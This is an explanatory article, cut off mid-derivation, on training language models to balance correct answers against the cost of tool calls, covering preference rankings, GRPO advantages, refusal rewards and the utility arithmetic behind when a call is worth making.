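# Training language models on ranked objectives that conflict: correct answers against the cost of tool calls

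## What does it mean to train a language model on several objectives?

A language model with access to a search engine can answer "In what year did the Suez Canal open?" in two ways. It can write "1869" immediately, using information stored in its parameters during training, or it can write a search query, wait for an outside program to run the search, read the results, and then answer. The request to the outside program is a tool call. Other tools include calculators, programs that run code, and larger language models.

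Each method has a drawback. An answer from memory may be wrong: the model may write 1859, the year digging began, instead of 1869. A search makes that mistake less likely, but it is unnecessary if the model would have written 1869 anyway. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Alignment for Efficient Tool Calling of Large Language Models* that the model must compose a query, wait for the results and process them before it can answer, which takes time and computation and may cost money. The retrieved text is added to the model's input, so the model may have to read several pages to give a one-word answer. Xu and colleagues observed both problems in the models of the time, which called tools for tasks they could complete alone and also answered unaided when they needed a tool.

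An objective is one thing that training should improve, and here there are two: correctness and low cost. Xu and colleagues combine them in a single ranking of answers, from best to worst: correct without a tool, correct with one, wrong without one, and wrong with one. The ranking puts correctness first, but a model trained on it may not, because training changes the probabilities of everything the model might write, across thousands of questions, using numbers that someone has to assign to the ranking.

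### Policies and rollouts

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and draws each one from a probability distribution that depends on the text so far. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and reward, such a rule is called a policy. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) defines a policy as a mapping from each situation to a probability distribution over actions. For a language model, the situation is the prompt and the action is the response. Given the Suez prompt, a policy might put 65% of its probability on responses that say 1869 directly, 10% on responses that give some other year directly, and 25% on responses that start with a search.

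Training changes these percentages, making some responses more likely and others less likely on the questions in the training set. It cannot build in a rule such as "search only when unsure", and the developer then has to find out how far the change carries over to other questions.

A rollout is one complete sampled attempt at a prompt, including any tool calls. In the standard setup Lambert describes, a rollout consists of one prompt and one completion, and it receives a single reward. Tool calls complicate this setup slightly, because search results come from outside the model and affect what it writes next. Lambert counts tool calls, code execution and web browsing as real multi-step actions, each with its own long-term consequences. If the whole attempt still receives only one reward, that number doesn't show whether the search was bad or the model read good results carelessly.

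### From a preference to a change in the model

Fine-tuning is further training of a model that has already learned language from a large body of text. The simplest kind is supervised fine-tuning. Developers collect prompts, write or select a good response to each, and adjust the parameters to make every token of those responses more probable. (They do this by minimising the sum of −log P(token) over the chosen responses.) A developer who wants fewer searches would pair the Suez question with the direct answer "1869", and a question about this morning's exchange rate with a search.

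Training a model to copy example responses has two drawbacks for teaching it to avoid unnecessary tool calls. The data contain no examples of responses to avoid. The right example also depends on the model. A direct answer of "1869" suits a model that can give the date correctly without a tool, but a model that can't may learn from such examples to skip the tool whether or not it can answer correctly.

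Pairwise preference training supplies the missing contrast. A person or a program compares two responses to the same prompt and marks the better one. To turn such marks into numbers, developers commonly assume the Bradley–Terry model, in which every response y has a hidden score r and

P(y₁ beats y₂) = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)) = σ(r₁ − r₂)

where σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)). Equal scores give each response a 50% chance of winning. A lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of three points gives 95%. A second network, the reward model, then learns to assign scores under which the marked winners come out ahead. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this step as logistic regression on differences in reward, and warns against reading a raw score as an absolute measure of worth.

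*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) shows that adding an amount that depends only on the prompt to every response's score changes neither the preferences nor the best policy, so only the gaps between scores matter. The size of a gap depends on how often one kind of response beats the other. If a rule always marks the correct answer as the winner, the comparisons determine the order of the scores but set no upper limit on the gap, and its final size depends on when and how training stops.

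In the classic form of reinforcement learning from human feedback, the policy is then trained using the reward model. The reward for each response is the model's score minus a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) drops the separate reward model and trains the policy directly on the preference pairs. Each step raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the other one, with both probabilities measured against those of the starting model. Pairs that the policy ranks in the wrong order have the largest effect on the update.

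When a program can check the answer, as with a date or a sum, the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, with no need to model anyone's preferences. Lambert calls this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards and places it after the other two as the newest stage of training. Tülu 3, an open model whose recipe he describes, was trained on roughly a million supervised fine-tuning examples, a million preference pairs, and then only about ten thousand prompts with verifiable rewards.

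### Rewards within a group

The usual algorithm for verifiable rewards is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. An older algorithm, proximal policy optimisation, trains an extra network, typically about as large as the policy, to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO replaces the prediction with a sample. The policy attempts the same prompt several times, and the average reward of the group serves as the expectation. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 attempts per question. Each rollout i in a group of G then gets an advantage:

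Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

Suppose the policy makes four attempts at the Suez question and gets three right. The rewards are 1, 1, 1 and 0, with a mean of 0.75. The squared distances from the mean are 0.0625 three times and 0.5625 once, which average 0.1875, so the standard deviation is √0.1875 = 0.433. Each right answer has an advantage of 0.25 / 0.433 = +0.58, and the wrong one has −0.75 / 0.433 = −1.73. (Software that divides by G − 1 when computing the standard deviation gives +0.5 and −1.5 instead.) As Lambert explains, a positive advantage makes a response more likely, a negative one makes it less likely, and zero leaves the policy unchanged.

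The advantages in a group sum to zero, so a rollout's advantage depends on how its reward compares with the others in the group. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, analyse this for right-or-wrong rewards. With k right answers out of G, the standard deviation of the rewards is √(k(G − k)) / G, and they prove that this number scales the prompt's contribution to the update. In a group of four, it is 0.5 for an even split, 0.433 for three against one, and zero when the answers are all right or all wrong, in which case the model learns nothing from the group.

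Groups in which the attempts are all right or all wrong are common. If the policy is right with probability p on each attempt, a group of G attempts is unanimous with probability p^G + (1 − p)^G, which is 32% for p = 0.75 and G = 4. On Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 mathematics problems with measured success rates, Bay and Yearick put the share at 44% for groups of eight.

*Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) applies the same advantage formula to mathematical reasoning with tools, where a rule-based checker scores each rollout. In the basic version of GRPO from *DeepSeekMath*, every token of a rollout gets the same advantage, which matters once rollouts include tool calls. If the model wrote a sensible search query in the wrong Suez rollout but then misread the results, the query would get the same −1.73 advantage as the misreading.

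The advantages are also all zero when every rollout in a group earns the same reward for being correct. Suppose all four rollouts correctly answer 1869, two of them after a search. A reward for correctness alone gives each a 1, so training on this group does not reduce searching. To discourage those two searches, the developer has to include the cost of tool calls in the reward.

### When the objectives pull apart

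Two objectives conflict when, past some point, improving one worsens the other. The Suez question alone may involve no conflict, since a model that has memorized the date can answer correctly without a tool call. The conflict comes from questions that the model gets right only some of the time without one. Here is an invented set of 100 questions, with four policies that a developer might end up with.

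| Policy | Correct answers | Calls | Correct − 0.3 × calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never search | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| Search on the toss of a coin | 75 | 50 | 60 |
| Search on the 50 questions where memory is least reliable | 85 | 50 | 70 |
| Always search | 90 | 100 | 60 |

The coin-tossing policy is worse than the selective policy, which makes the same fifty calls and gets ten more answers right. The other three policies make up the Pareto front of this group, the set of policies that none of the four can beat on one objective without doing worse on the other. A policy that isn't on the front can improve on both objectives. A training method may therefore cut calls without hurting accuracy because it started with such a policy, and that gain is little evidence of what happens on the front, where someone has to choose between fewer calls and more correct answers.

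The standard way to choose is to add the objectives up. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Orchestrator*, write the general form as R = w₁r₁ + … + w_K r_K, with one reward r for each objective and non-negative weights w that sum to one. For correctness and cost it is handier to fix the worth of a correct answer at 1 and write

R = correctness − λ × calls

where λ is the penalty weight. The last column of the table uses λ = 0.3, and the selective policy wins. Below 0.1 the policy that always searches would win, and above 0.5 the one that never does. Changing the weights thus moves the choice along the front, and Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives*, draw their fronts in this way, from eleven weightings of two rewards.

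Whatever its value, λ sets an exchange rate between tool calls and correct answers. At 0.3, saving four calls outweighs losing one correct answer, even if training on the sum goes exactly to plan, which it often does not. Someone who always puts correctness first would choose the bottom row of the table and accept fifty extra calls for five more correct answers.

Correctness and brevity conflict in much the same way, because long reasoning that helps solve a hard problem is wasted on an easy one. Xu and colleagues cite findings that reasoning models overthink simple tasks and underthink difficult ones. *MetaAligner* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives helpfulness and harmlessness as its example of contradictory objectives. A full answer to a question about poisons, for instance, would help a poisoner as well as a toxicology student.

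Much of the multi-objective research of 2023 and 2024 dealt with pairs like the last one and with the need for a new training run for every new weighting. Rewarded Soups (2023) trained one model per objective and averaged their parameters. MODPO and CPO (2024) trained directly on preference data for several objectives, without reinforcement learning, while RiC and DPA (2024) wrote the desired reward scores into the prompt. Shi and colleagues combined the next-token predictions of single-objective models as they generated text. With three objectives weighted equally, they reported an overall reward 12.8% higher than parameter averaging achieved. These methods still need a person to supply the weights. Liu and colleagues argue that users often cannot specify the right weights for a given prompt, so they train a small network to infer them from the prompt.

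## How do correctness and cost become one ranking of answers?

Xu and colleagues start from two separate rules. Both concern a score s, which measures how good a response is as an answer to a given prompt:

- s(correct) > s(wrong)
- s(no tool) > s(tool)

Every response falls under both rules, because it is either right or wrong and either includes a tool call or doesn't. That makes four response categories: correct without a tool (nc), correct with a tool (tc), wrong without a tool (nw) and wrong with a tool (tw). Xu and colleagues combine the rules into one chain:

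s(nc) > s(tc) > s(nw) > s(tw)

One link in this chain doesn't follow from the two rules. Comparing the categories two at a time shows which one it is.

| Pair | Better on correctness | Better on cost | Ranks higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| nc and tc | tie | nc | nc |
| nc and nw | nc | tie | nc |
| nc and tw | nc | nc | nc |
| tc and tw | tc | tie | tc |
| nw and tw | tie | nw | nw |
| tc and nw | tc | nw | open |

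In five of the six pairs, one response is at least as good on both objectives and better on at least one, so anyone who accepts both objectives has to rank it higher. The remaining pair is a right answer that took a search and a wrong answer that took none. Taken literally, the two rules rank this pair in opposite orders, so one rule has to take priority.

Four categories can stand in 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 orders. Since nc wins all three of its comparisons, it has to come first, and since tw loses all three of its own, it has to come last. Only the middle two can still change places, which leaves two orders:

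- correctness-first: nc, tc, nw, tw
- thrift-first: nc, nw, tc, tw

Each of these rankings is a strict priority, which mathematicians call a lexicographic order because dictionaries sort words the same way, using the second letter only when the first letters match. In the correctness-first ranking, cost matters only when both answers are right or both are wrong, while in the thrift-first ranking, correctness matters only when both answers used a tool or neither did.

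Xu and colleagues choose the correctness-first order. They explain that an ideal model uses tools only when it can't solve a problem alone, but they don't separately argue for ranking a correct answer with a tool (tc) above a wrong answer without one (nw). The obvious argument is that the thrift-first order ranks every response without a tool above every response with one. The best model under that order would never call a tool, and a developer could get the same result by removing the tool.

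That is a good reason to reject thrift-first for a search engine, but it depends on what the developer wants the tool for, because the two objectives don't determine which of them matters more. If each tool call woke an engineer at three in the morning, and the question were the name of a film, many people would accept a wrong answer to avoid the call. *Priority-Preserving Advantage Aggregation for Multi-Reward Policy Optimization* (2026) makes the same choice as Xu and colleagues and explicitly presents it as an experimental setting, with correctness as the primary reward and tool-call efficiency as the auxiliary one.

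Some developers reject the second rule. *Visual Reasoning through Tool-supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes DeepEyes, a method for training models to examine images with visual tools, which adds a bonus when an answer is correct and the model used a tool. The bonus ranks correct answers with a tool call above correct answers without one, and ranks wrong answers equally whether or not the model used a tool. This suits a developer who is still trying to get a model to use its tools. *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?* (2026) tested a bonus of 0.1 for correct answers with a tool call on Qwen2.5-VL, a model that can crop and enlarge parts of an image. The model then called the tool much more often on questions it got wrong without it, but also on questions it already got right.

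### Wrong answers and lucky guesses

The correctness-first order ranks a wrong answer that used fewer tool calls above a wrong answer that used more. This is hard to dispute as a comparison of results, because the user gets a wrong answer either way and one took longer. It is more doubtful as a lesson for a model, because the model can't predict that a search will fail. Searching for an obscure date was sensible even if it turned up a bad page, and the failed search may also leave a list of pages that the user can check.

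Several reward designs for search agents (models that search repeatedly while they work on a question) depart from the ranking at this point. In *SAAS* (2026), the search term applies only when the final answer is fully correct, so it doesn't rank wrong answers by cost. According to the reward table in *A Comprehensive Survey on Reinforcement Learning-based Agentic Search* (2025), IKEA gives a wrong answer 0 if the model didn't search and a separate constant if it did. A positive constant would put tw above nw, rewarding a model that lacks the answer for searching.

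The order also places a lucky guess above a checked answer. Suppose a model has a one-in-five chance of recalling when the Suez Canal opened, answers without searching, and happens to be right. That rollout is nc, and it outranks a rollout in which the model searched and gave the same date. Because the category depends on how the attempt turned out, a sound decision to search can rank below a reckless guess. Over many attempts, the failed guesses count against guessing, since nw is below tc, but how heavily they count depends on the size of the gaps between categories, which an order doesn't specify.

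On many questions, a model can't reach the top category except by a lucky guess. Xu and colleagues give the example of the weather on a particular day, which a model can't have learned in training. For such questions, tc is the best response otherwise available, so the model only has to learn to make the call. The ranking matters mainly where the knowledge in the model overlaps with the knowledge available through the tool, which is why Xu and colleagues ran their experiments on arithmetic, trivia and mathematics.

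### Turning the order into preference pairs

A ranking can mechanically supply the pairs of answers for direct preference optimisation. For example, a model with a calculator might get the prompt "What is 37 × 48?", for which the right answer is 1,776.

| Category | Response |
|---|---|
| nc | The model answers 1,776 directly. |
| tc | The model enters 37 × 48 in the calculator and answers 1,776. |
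| nw | The model answers 1,676 directly. |
| tw | The model enters 37 × 84 by mistake and answers 3,108. |

The correctness-first order yields six pairs, written here with the winner first: nc–tc, nc–nw, nc–tw, tc–nw, tc–tw and nw–tw. The thrift-first order reverses only tc–nw.

The pair tc–nw is also the only one in which a response with a tool call ranks above a response without one. The response that uses the calculator ranks lower in nc–tc, nc–tw and nw–tw, and in nc–nw and tc–tw either both responses use it or neither does. Only the comparison between 1,776 with the calculator and 1,676 without it can therefore encourage the model to use the calculator. If a developer left that pair out because the objectives conflict on it, no response with a tool call would rank above a direct answer in the dataset.

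Real samples seldom contain exactly one response of each kind. Suppose eight rollouts give three nc, two tc, two nw and one tw. Of the 28 possible pairs, five match responses from the same category, which leaves 23 usable pairs, four of them tc–nw. If the model always gets the question right, with or without the calculator, every usable pair is nc–tc and training discourages calls, as it should. But training also discourages calls when the model always gets the question wrong, even with the tool, because every usable pair is then nw–tw. These are the questions that are too hard for the model, and no pair trains it to try a better query.

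The method for picking pairs matters too. *RaTA-Tool* (2026), which trains a model to select the right tool for a request, makes the best-ranked candidate the winner, draws the loser at random from the rest, and discards a request if all its candidates tie. With the four answers about 37 × 48, nc would win every time. The pair tc–nw would appear only for prompts where no sample was right without the tool. A developer may want this, since the tool is most useful on those prompts, but the restriction comes from the method for picking pairs and isn't required by the ranking.

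Xu and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning on examples labelled "answer directly" or "call the tool" rather than on pairs of this kind, so their results don't test how well a model learns the order from the six comparisons.

### Adding "I don't know"

A refusal such as "I don't know" doesn't fit neatly into any of the four categories, because it is neither correct nor misleading. Most people would rank it between a right answer and a wrong one, though this is a further value judgement. In a quiz with no penalty for errors, a refusal scores no more than a wrong answer, so guessing can only help.

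Ranking refusal between correct and wrong answers gives three outcomes. Each can occur with or without a tool call, which makes six categories. The two new ones are refusal without a tool (nr) and refusal with a tool (tr). The objectives determine the order of 12 of the 15 pairs of categories and conflict on the other three: tc against nr, tc against nw, and tr against nw. Of the 720 possible orders of the six categories, five are consistent with those 12 pairs.

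| Order, best to worst | When a tool call is worth making |
|---|---|
| nc, tc, nr, tr, nw, tw | Whenever it improves the outcome (correctness-first) |
| nc, tc, nr, nw, tr, tw | When it produces a right answer |
| nc, nr, tc, tr, nw, tw | When it prevents a wrong answer |
| nc, nr, tc, nw, tr, tw | When it turns a wrong answer into a right one |
| nc, nr, nw, tc, tr, tw | Never (thrift-first) |

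With two outcomes, both admissible orders were strict priorities. With three, compromises are also admissible. A firm that pays heavily for searches and fears errors might choose nc, nr, tc, tr, nw, tw. This order ranks admitting ignorance without a search above finding the correct answer with one, but it ranks both correct answers and admissions of ignorance above any wrong answer, even when they required a search. The correctness-first order never ranks a worse answer higher because it avoided a search, so even a search that ends in "I couldn't find it" ranks above a wrong answer given without searching.

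None of these orders indicates which situation a model is in. *KbSD* (2026) distinguishes four situations, according to whether the model's memory is reliable and whether the search results are. The model should combine the two sources if both are reliable, rely on the better one if only one is, and refuse to answer if neither is. *KbSD* argues that a simple right-or-wrong reward penalises a bad response without indicating which of these the model should have done. A ranking with six categories has the same weakness to a lesser degree, since tw still covers both cases where the model should have refused and cases where it should have trusted its memory.

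Hongshen Xu's group has also ranked outcomes for a different problem, tool hallucination, in which a model picks an unsuitable tool or invents the inputs for it, such as a user ID that nobody supplied. For whole tasks, *Reducing Tool Hallucination via Reliability Alignment* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) ranks success above failure, and failure above a hallucinated result, because a made-up result can convince the user that the task is done. For single steps, it ranks a correct tool call first, then an "indecisive" action (asking the user for details or switching tools), then a hallucinated call.

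Here an honest failure ranks where refusal does among the six categories. The ranking for efficient tool calling treats a call as a cost, and its best response avoids one. But in the ranking for reliability, a correct call is the best step a model can take, because the model can't do these tasks, such as looking up records through an online service, from memory. The number of calls appears only in a separate evaluation score, which awards 20 points for success and deducts up to 10 for surplus calls and 10 for a hallucination.

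Xu and colleagues built a training method called Relign on this ranking. They first used supervised fine-tuning to teach models the indecisive actions. They then sampled ten attempts at a time, had GPT-4o sort the steps into the three kinds, and formed 14,000 to 19,000 pairs per model, covering all three comparisons. On a benchmark of 958 tasks, many of them deliberately unsolvable, the share of tool calls that Llama 3.1 8B hallucinated fell from 50.8% to 14.6%. Its average number of calls per task also fell, from 2.2 to 1.5, although the ranking has no term for cost.

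Preference training without the supervised stage lowered the hallucination rate only to 46.1%, probably because a model that almost never asks the user for details produces few samples in which asking could be preferred. GPT-4o also judged hallucinations in the final test, so the models may partly have learned to match its judgments, though Xu and colleagues report that these were 92.7% accurate against human assessment.

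### Training on right, refused and wrong

In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested a three-level ranking more cleanly by leaving out the choice of tools. They trained models with a reward of +1 for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −1 for a wrong answer. For comparison, they trained the same models with a two-level reward of +1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else. They used GRPO with questions from the factual benchmark CRAG, and tested the models on CRAG and three other question sets. In one condition the models answered from memory. In the other they received retrieved documents with every question, so they never had to decide whether to search.

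The middle level lets the model learn to prefer a refusal to a wrong answer. If a group has two responses, one a refusal and the other wrong, the two-level reward gives both −1, so both advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the group. The three-level reward gives them 0 and −1, with a mean of −0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so the refusal has an advantage of +1 and the wrong answer −1. If the other response is correct instead, the scores are 0 and +1, and the refusal has an advantage of −1. Training therefore encourages refusal on questions where the model's other responses are wrong and discourages it where the model can find the answer.

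For Llama 3.1 8B on CRAG, with documents supplied, the percentages came out as follows.

| Training | Correct | Refused | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (prompt only) | 48.8 | 7.7 | 43.5 |
| Two-level reward | 60.3 | 0.2 | 39.5 |
| Three-level reward | 56.6 | 24.0 | 19.4 |

The three-level reward halved the wrong answers. Of the questions the model answered, it got 74% right, compared with 60% under the two-level reward. On a subset of hard questions that almost no method answered correctly, the model trained with the three-level reward refused 84.5% of the time, while the one trained with the two-level reward almost never refused and got nearly all of them wrong.

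Training with the three-level reward also produced fewer correct answers than training with the two-level reward, even though the three-level reward ranks correct answers highest. This held for both models and all four question sets, with and without documents. When Llama had to answer from memory, it averaged 31.0% correct after three-level training, slightly below its 32.1% without training.

The arithmetic of the reward explains most of this. If the model has probability p of being right, the expected reward for an attempt is p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1, which is higher than the 0 for refusing only when p is above one half. A model that follows the reward should therefore refuse a question it would get right 40% of the time, which eliminates the correct answers along with the wrong ones. A user who fears errors may prefer this, but it means the reward can reduce the number of correct answers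 even though it ranks them above all other responses.

Wei and colleagues also tried to teach similar preferences through DPO. When none of 256 sampled answers to a question was right, they ranked "I don't know" above a wrong answer. For all other questions, they ranked a correct answer above a wrong one. Averaged over the four question sets with documents, the DPO model was wrong 51.1% of the time, against 18.8% for the model with the three-level reward. Repeating the procedure with fresh samples lowered the DPO model's error rate to 31.7% in the third round, but it then rose to 42.8%. Part of the gap between the two models may arise because the DPO pairs never compare a correct answer with a refusal, which is one of the three comparisons in the ranking. Wei and colleagues attribute the gap to the fixed dataset, which can't adapt as the model changes.

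The judge that sorts responses into categories mattered as much as the method. In the main runs, a language model decided whether an answer matched the reference. When Wei and colleagues replaced it with a simple rule-based checker, the trained model answered only 3.6% of CRAG questions incorrectly, but it refused nearly all the rest and answered almost none correctly. If a checker marks right answers wrong because of their phrasing, refusing is the safest response to almost every question.

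In a further test, the researchers kept the order of the three outcomes and changed only the reward for refusing. At −0.5, attempting an answer has a higher expected reward than refusing when p is above 25%, and at +0.5 only when p is above 75%. On CRAG with documents, as the reward for refusing rose from −0.5 to 0 to +0.5, the refusal rate rose from 15.4% to 24.0% to 33.7%, and the share of correct answers fell from 57.7% to 56.6% to 50.5%. Wei and colleagues recommend 0, based on a score that subtracts wrong answers from correct ones. That score is the average reward when refusals earn 0, so it favours the model trained with that reward.

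## Does the ranking say when a call is worth its cost?

The order of the three outcomes didn't determine how often Wei and colleagues' model refused, and tool calls raise the same problem. The correctness-first ranking orders finished answers, but a model must decide whether to call a tool before it has an answer to rank.

Suppose a model answers a question correctly with probability p without the tool and with probability q with it. Answering unaided leads to nc with probability p and to nw otherwise, while calling the tool leads to tc with probability q and to tw otherwise. The ranking from best to worst is nc, tc, nw, tw. A correct unaided answer is the best outcome and a wrong answer after a call is the worst, but a correct answer after a call ranks above a wrong unaided answer. Choosing whether to call therefore requires a judgement about how much better each category is than the next,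 which the ranking doesn't provide.

### The price of a call

To compare whole policies, Xu and colleagues add a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome so that averages have a meaning:

u = correct − α × tool

Here "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and "tool" is 1 for a response with a call and 0 for one without. The price α states how much correctness one call is held to be worth. The categories then have these values:

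| Category | Value |
|---|---|
| nc | 1 |
| tc | 1 − α |
| nw | 0 |
| tw | −α |

The values follow the correctness-first order if 1 > 1 − α > 0 > −α. The comparisons nc–tc and nw–tw require α to be above 0, and tc–nw requires it to be below 1. So every price between 0 and 1 reproduces the ranking exactly. (At a price above 1, the values follow the thrift-first order instead.)

The average value of answering unaided is p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p. The average value of calling is q(1 − α) + (1 − q)(−α) = q − α. The model should therefore call only if

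q − p > α

A call is worth making only if it raises the chance of a right answer by more than α, the penalty for the call. Suppose a search gives the right year for the Suez Canal 95% of the time. The model should then search if its memory is right less than 55% of the time at α = 0.4, or less than 94% of the time at α = 0.01. A model that recalls the year correctly 80% of the time should therefore answer from memory at α = 0.4 and search at α = 0.01, even though both values order every pair of categories as the ranking does.

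With a penalty of α per call, one extra correct answer justifies 1/α calls. That is 2.5 calls when α is 0.4 and 100 when α is 0.01.

Xu and colleagues set the penalty α at 0.2 for a calculator, 0.4 for a search engine and 0.6 for a stronger reasoning model, to reflect their increasing computation and delay. On the trivia benchmark TriviaQA, Llama 3.1 8B got 62.5% right when it never searched and 95.8% when it always did. With the search penalty of 0.4, never searching scores higher, by 62.5 points to 55.8. With the calculator's penalty of 0.2, always searching would score higher, by 75.8 to 62.5. The two policies score the same at α = 0.333, where the penalty equals the gain in accuracy from a call.

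The formula charges the same for a call whether or not it leads to a right answer, which is one more thing the ranking doesn't require. Any utility function can be rescaled so that nc is worth 1 and nw is worth 0, so the most general version has two free numbers. Let tc be worth 1 − a and tw be worth −b, with a between 0 and 1 and b above 0. The model should then call if

q(1 − a) − (1 − q)b > p

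On a hard question with p = 0.1 and q = 0.3, if a and b are both 0.4, the expected reward is −0.1 for calling and 0.1 for answering unaided, so the model should guess. If b drops to 0.01 and a stays at 0.4, the expected reward for calling rises to 0.173, so the model should search. The order of the four categories is again the same in both cases.

Scores that look like mere labels also set a trade-off between correct answers and tool calls. If a developer scores the categories 4, 3, 2 and 1, the drop from nc to tc is half the drop from nc to nw, so the scores penalize a call half as much as a wrong answer. Few people would accept that trade-off for a web search if asked directly.

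### What the order can settle by itself

The ranking does settle some choices between gambles, namely those where one policy has first-order stochastic dominance over another. This means that for every category in the ranking, the dominant policy is at least as likely to produce that category or a better one, and for at least one category it is more likely to.

To see why this is the right test, write the average utility of a policy as a sum. Every response earns at least the value of tw. It earns the gap between tw and nw if it lands in nw or better, the gap between nw and tc if it lands in tc or better, and the gap between tc and nc if it lands in nc. The average is

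u(tw) + [u(nw) − u(tw)] × P(nw or better) + [u(tc) − u(nw)] × P(tc or better) + [u(nc) − u(tc)] × P(nc)

The ranking requires all three gaps to be positive but doesn't set their sizes. If one policy's three probabilities are all at least as high as another's, its average is at least as high whatever the gaps are. If each policy has a higher probability somewhere, either can have the higher average, because one gap can be large enough to outweigh the others.

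We can test this on the four invented policies from the table of 100 questions. We assume that a search finds the right answer 90% of the time, whether the question is easy or hard.

| Policy | nc | tc or better | nw or better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never search | 60 | 60 | 100 |
| Search on the toss of a coin | 30 | 75 | 95 |
| Search where memory is least reliable | 40 | 85 | 95 |
| Always search | 0 | 90 | 90 |

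Selective searching dominates tossing a coin because it is ahead in two columns and level in the third. The other five pairs are incomparable. For example, never searching produces more nc and no tw, but always searching produces thirty more correct answers, and the order doesn't determine which matters more.

For a single question, the test settles even fewer cases. Answering unaided dominates calling when p is at least as high as q, meaning the tool doesn't help. Calling dominates only when p = 0 and q = 1, meaning the model is certain to fail alone and certain to succeed with the tool. The ranking doesn't determine which is better in the cases between these, which include nearly every case where a search engine is useful.

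Decision theorists call a set of preferences complete if it compares every pair of options. Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, do not require completeness. They let an expert prefer one of two courses of action, call them equal, or call them incomparable because each is better on a different objective. They argue that incomparable pairs, which developers usually discard as noise, carry information because they show where the objectives conflict. An evaluator with only the correctness-first ranking should label "never search" and "always search" incomparable.

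Incomplete preferences can be rational. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, most decision theorists require only that such preferences can be completed without contradiction. The ranking meets this requirement because any α between 0 and 1 completes it. But a trained model has to do something on every question, so training completes the ranking in some way even if the developer never chooses a value for α.

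### Giving correctness strict priority over cost

A developer might try to avoid specifying how much accuracy a call must add by ranking policies by expected accuracy and using the number of calls only to break ties. On a single question, the model should then call whenever q > p.

Under this rule, any gain in accuracy justifies any number of calls. If a search raises the chance of a right answer from 94.9% to 95%, the model should search every time, even though this yields only one extra correct answer per thousand searches. It should do the same if the yield is one per million. Cost counts only when p and q are exactly equal, which almost never happens, so the second objective has next to no effect on behaviour.

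Strict priority also extends to gambles in more than one way. Someone could apply it to the categories from the top down, maximising the chance of nc first and considering tc only to break ties. Calling never produces nc, so this version forbids calls whenever p is above zero. Both versions are strict and rank single answers as nc, tc, nw, tw, but they lead to opposite decisions on most questions.

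Strict priority on expected accuracy violates continuity, a standard axiom of rational choice. As the philosopher Stefansson states it, if someone prefers A to B and B to C, there is some probability at which they are indifferent between B for certain and a gamble between A and C. Let A be a right answer without a call, B a right answer with a call, and C a wrong answer without a call. Under strict priority, B for certain beats a gamble with any chance of C, because B is always correct. If that chance is zero, the gamble is just A, which beats B because it saves the call. So there is no probability at which the two options are ranked equally, as continuity requires.

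Under the utility u, a gamble with a 1 − α chance of A is as good as a call that is certain to give the right answer. The penalty α for a call is therefore also the risk of error that someone would accept to avoid that call. By this measure, Xu and colleagues' penalty for a search looks high, because it means accepting a 40% chance of a wrong answer to save one search.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1947 that anyone whose preferences satisfy four axioms (completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence) chooses as if maximising the average of some utility function. Independence means that mixing the same third gamble into two options doesn't change which is better. Strict priority on expected accuracy satisfies every axiom except continuity, so no assignment of numbers to the four categories can reproduce it in every case. Any such numbers imply finite values of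 a and b, so some gains in accuracy will be too small to justify a call.

Failing the axiom isn't necessarily a mistake. Stefansson notes that many people intuitively think continuity cannot hold in every case. Preferences without it can still be represented numerically by giving each gamble a list of numbers, compared in order, instead of a single number. The online essay *VNM expected utility theory* discusses such a construction as Hausner's lexicographic utility. Still, the lack of an exchange rate between correct answers and tool calls is hard to defend for a trivia question, since even a hospital pharmacist who checks every dose eventually stops checking and hands over the medicine.

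Gérard Debreu showed in the 1950s that numerical scores sometimes can't represent a strict priority ranking, even when nothing is uncertain. Suppose accuracy and cost can each take any value in a continuous range, the more accurate option always ranks higher, and cost only breaks ties. Each level of accuracy then needs its own interval of scores, running from its most expensive option to its cheapest. These intervals can't overlap, because every option at a higher accuracy must score above every option at a lower one. Each interval contains at least one fraction, but a continuous range has more levels of accuracy than there are fractions, so the intervals can't all fit on the number line.

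This result does not apply to the four response categories, because there are only four and the scores 4, 3, 2 and 1 represent their order. It does not apply to a finite test either. On 100 questions with at most one call each, a penalty of 0.009 per call keeps the total penalty below 1, so one extra correct answer always outweighs it. But the same penalty makes the model decline a search that would raise its chance of answering a question correctly from 94% to 94.5%. A scoring rule can therefore rank finished results strictly by accuracy first, yet still lead the model to give up some accuracy to avoid a call when the outcome is uncertain.

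### Adding a price for errors

Once a model can refuse to answer, a second price comes in. Let a right answer be worth 1, a refusal 0 and a wrong answer −k, with α deducted for a call as before. Answering unaided is worth p − k(1 − p) on average, which is above zero only if

p > k / (1 + k)

The reward of +1, 0 and −1 that Wei and colleagues used has k = 1 and therefore a threshold of one half. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes starting from a confidence threshold and deriving the penalty from it. An examiner picks a threshold t, tells the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, and deducts t/(1 − t) points for a mistake. The penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 50%, 3 for 75% and 9 for 90%.

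Calling and then answering is worth q − k(1 − q) − α. Subtracting the value of answering unaided shows that calling is better if

(1 + k)(q − p) > α

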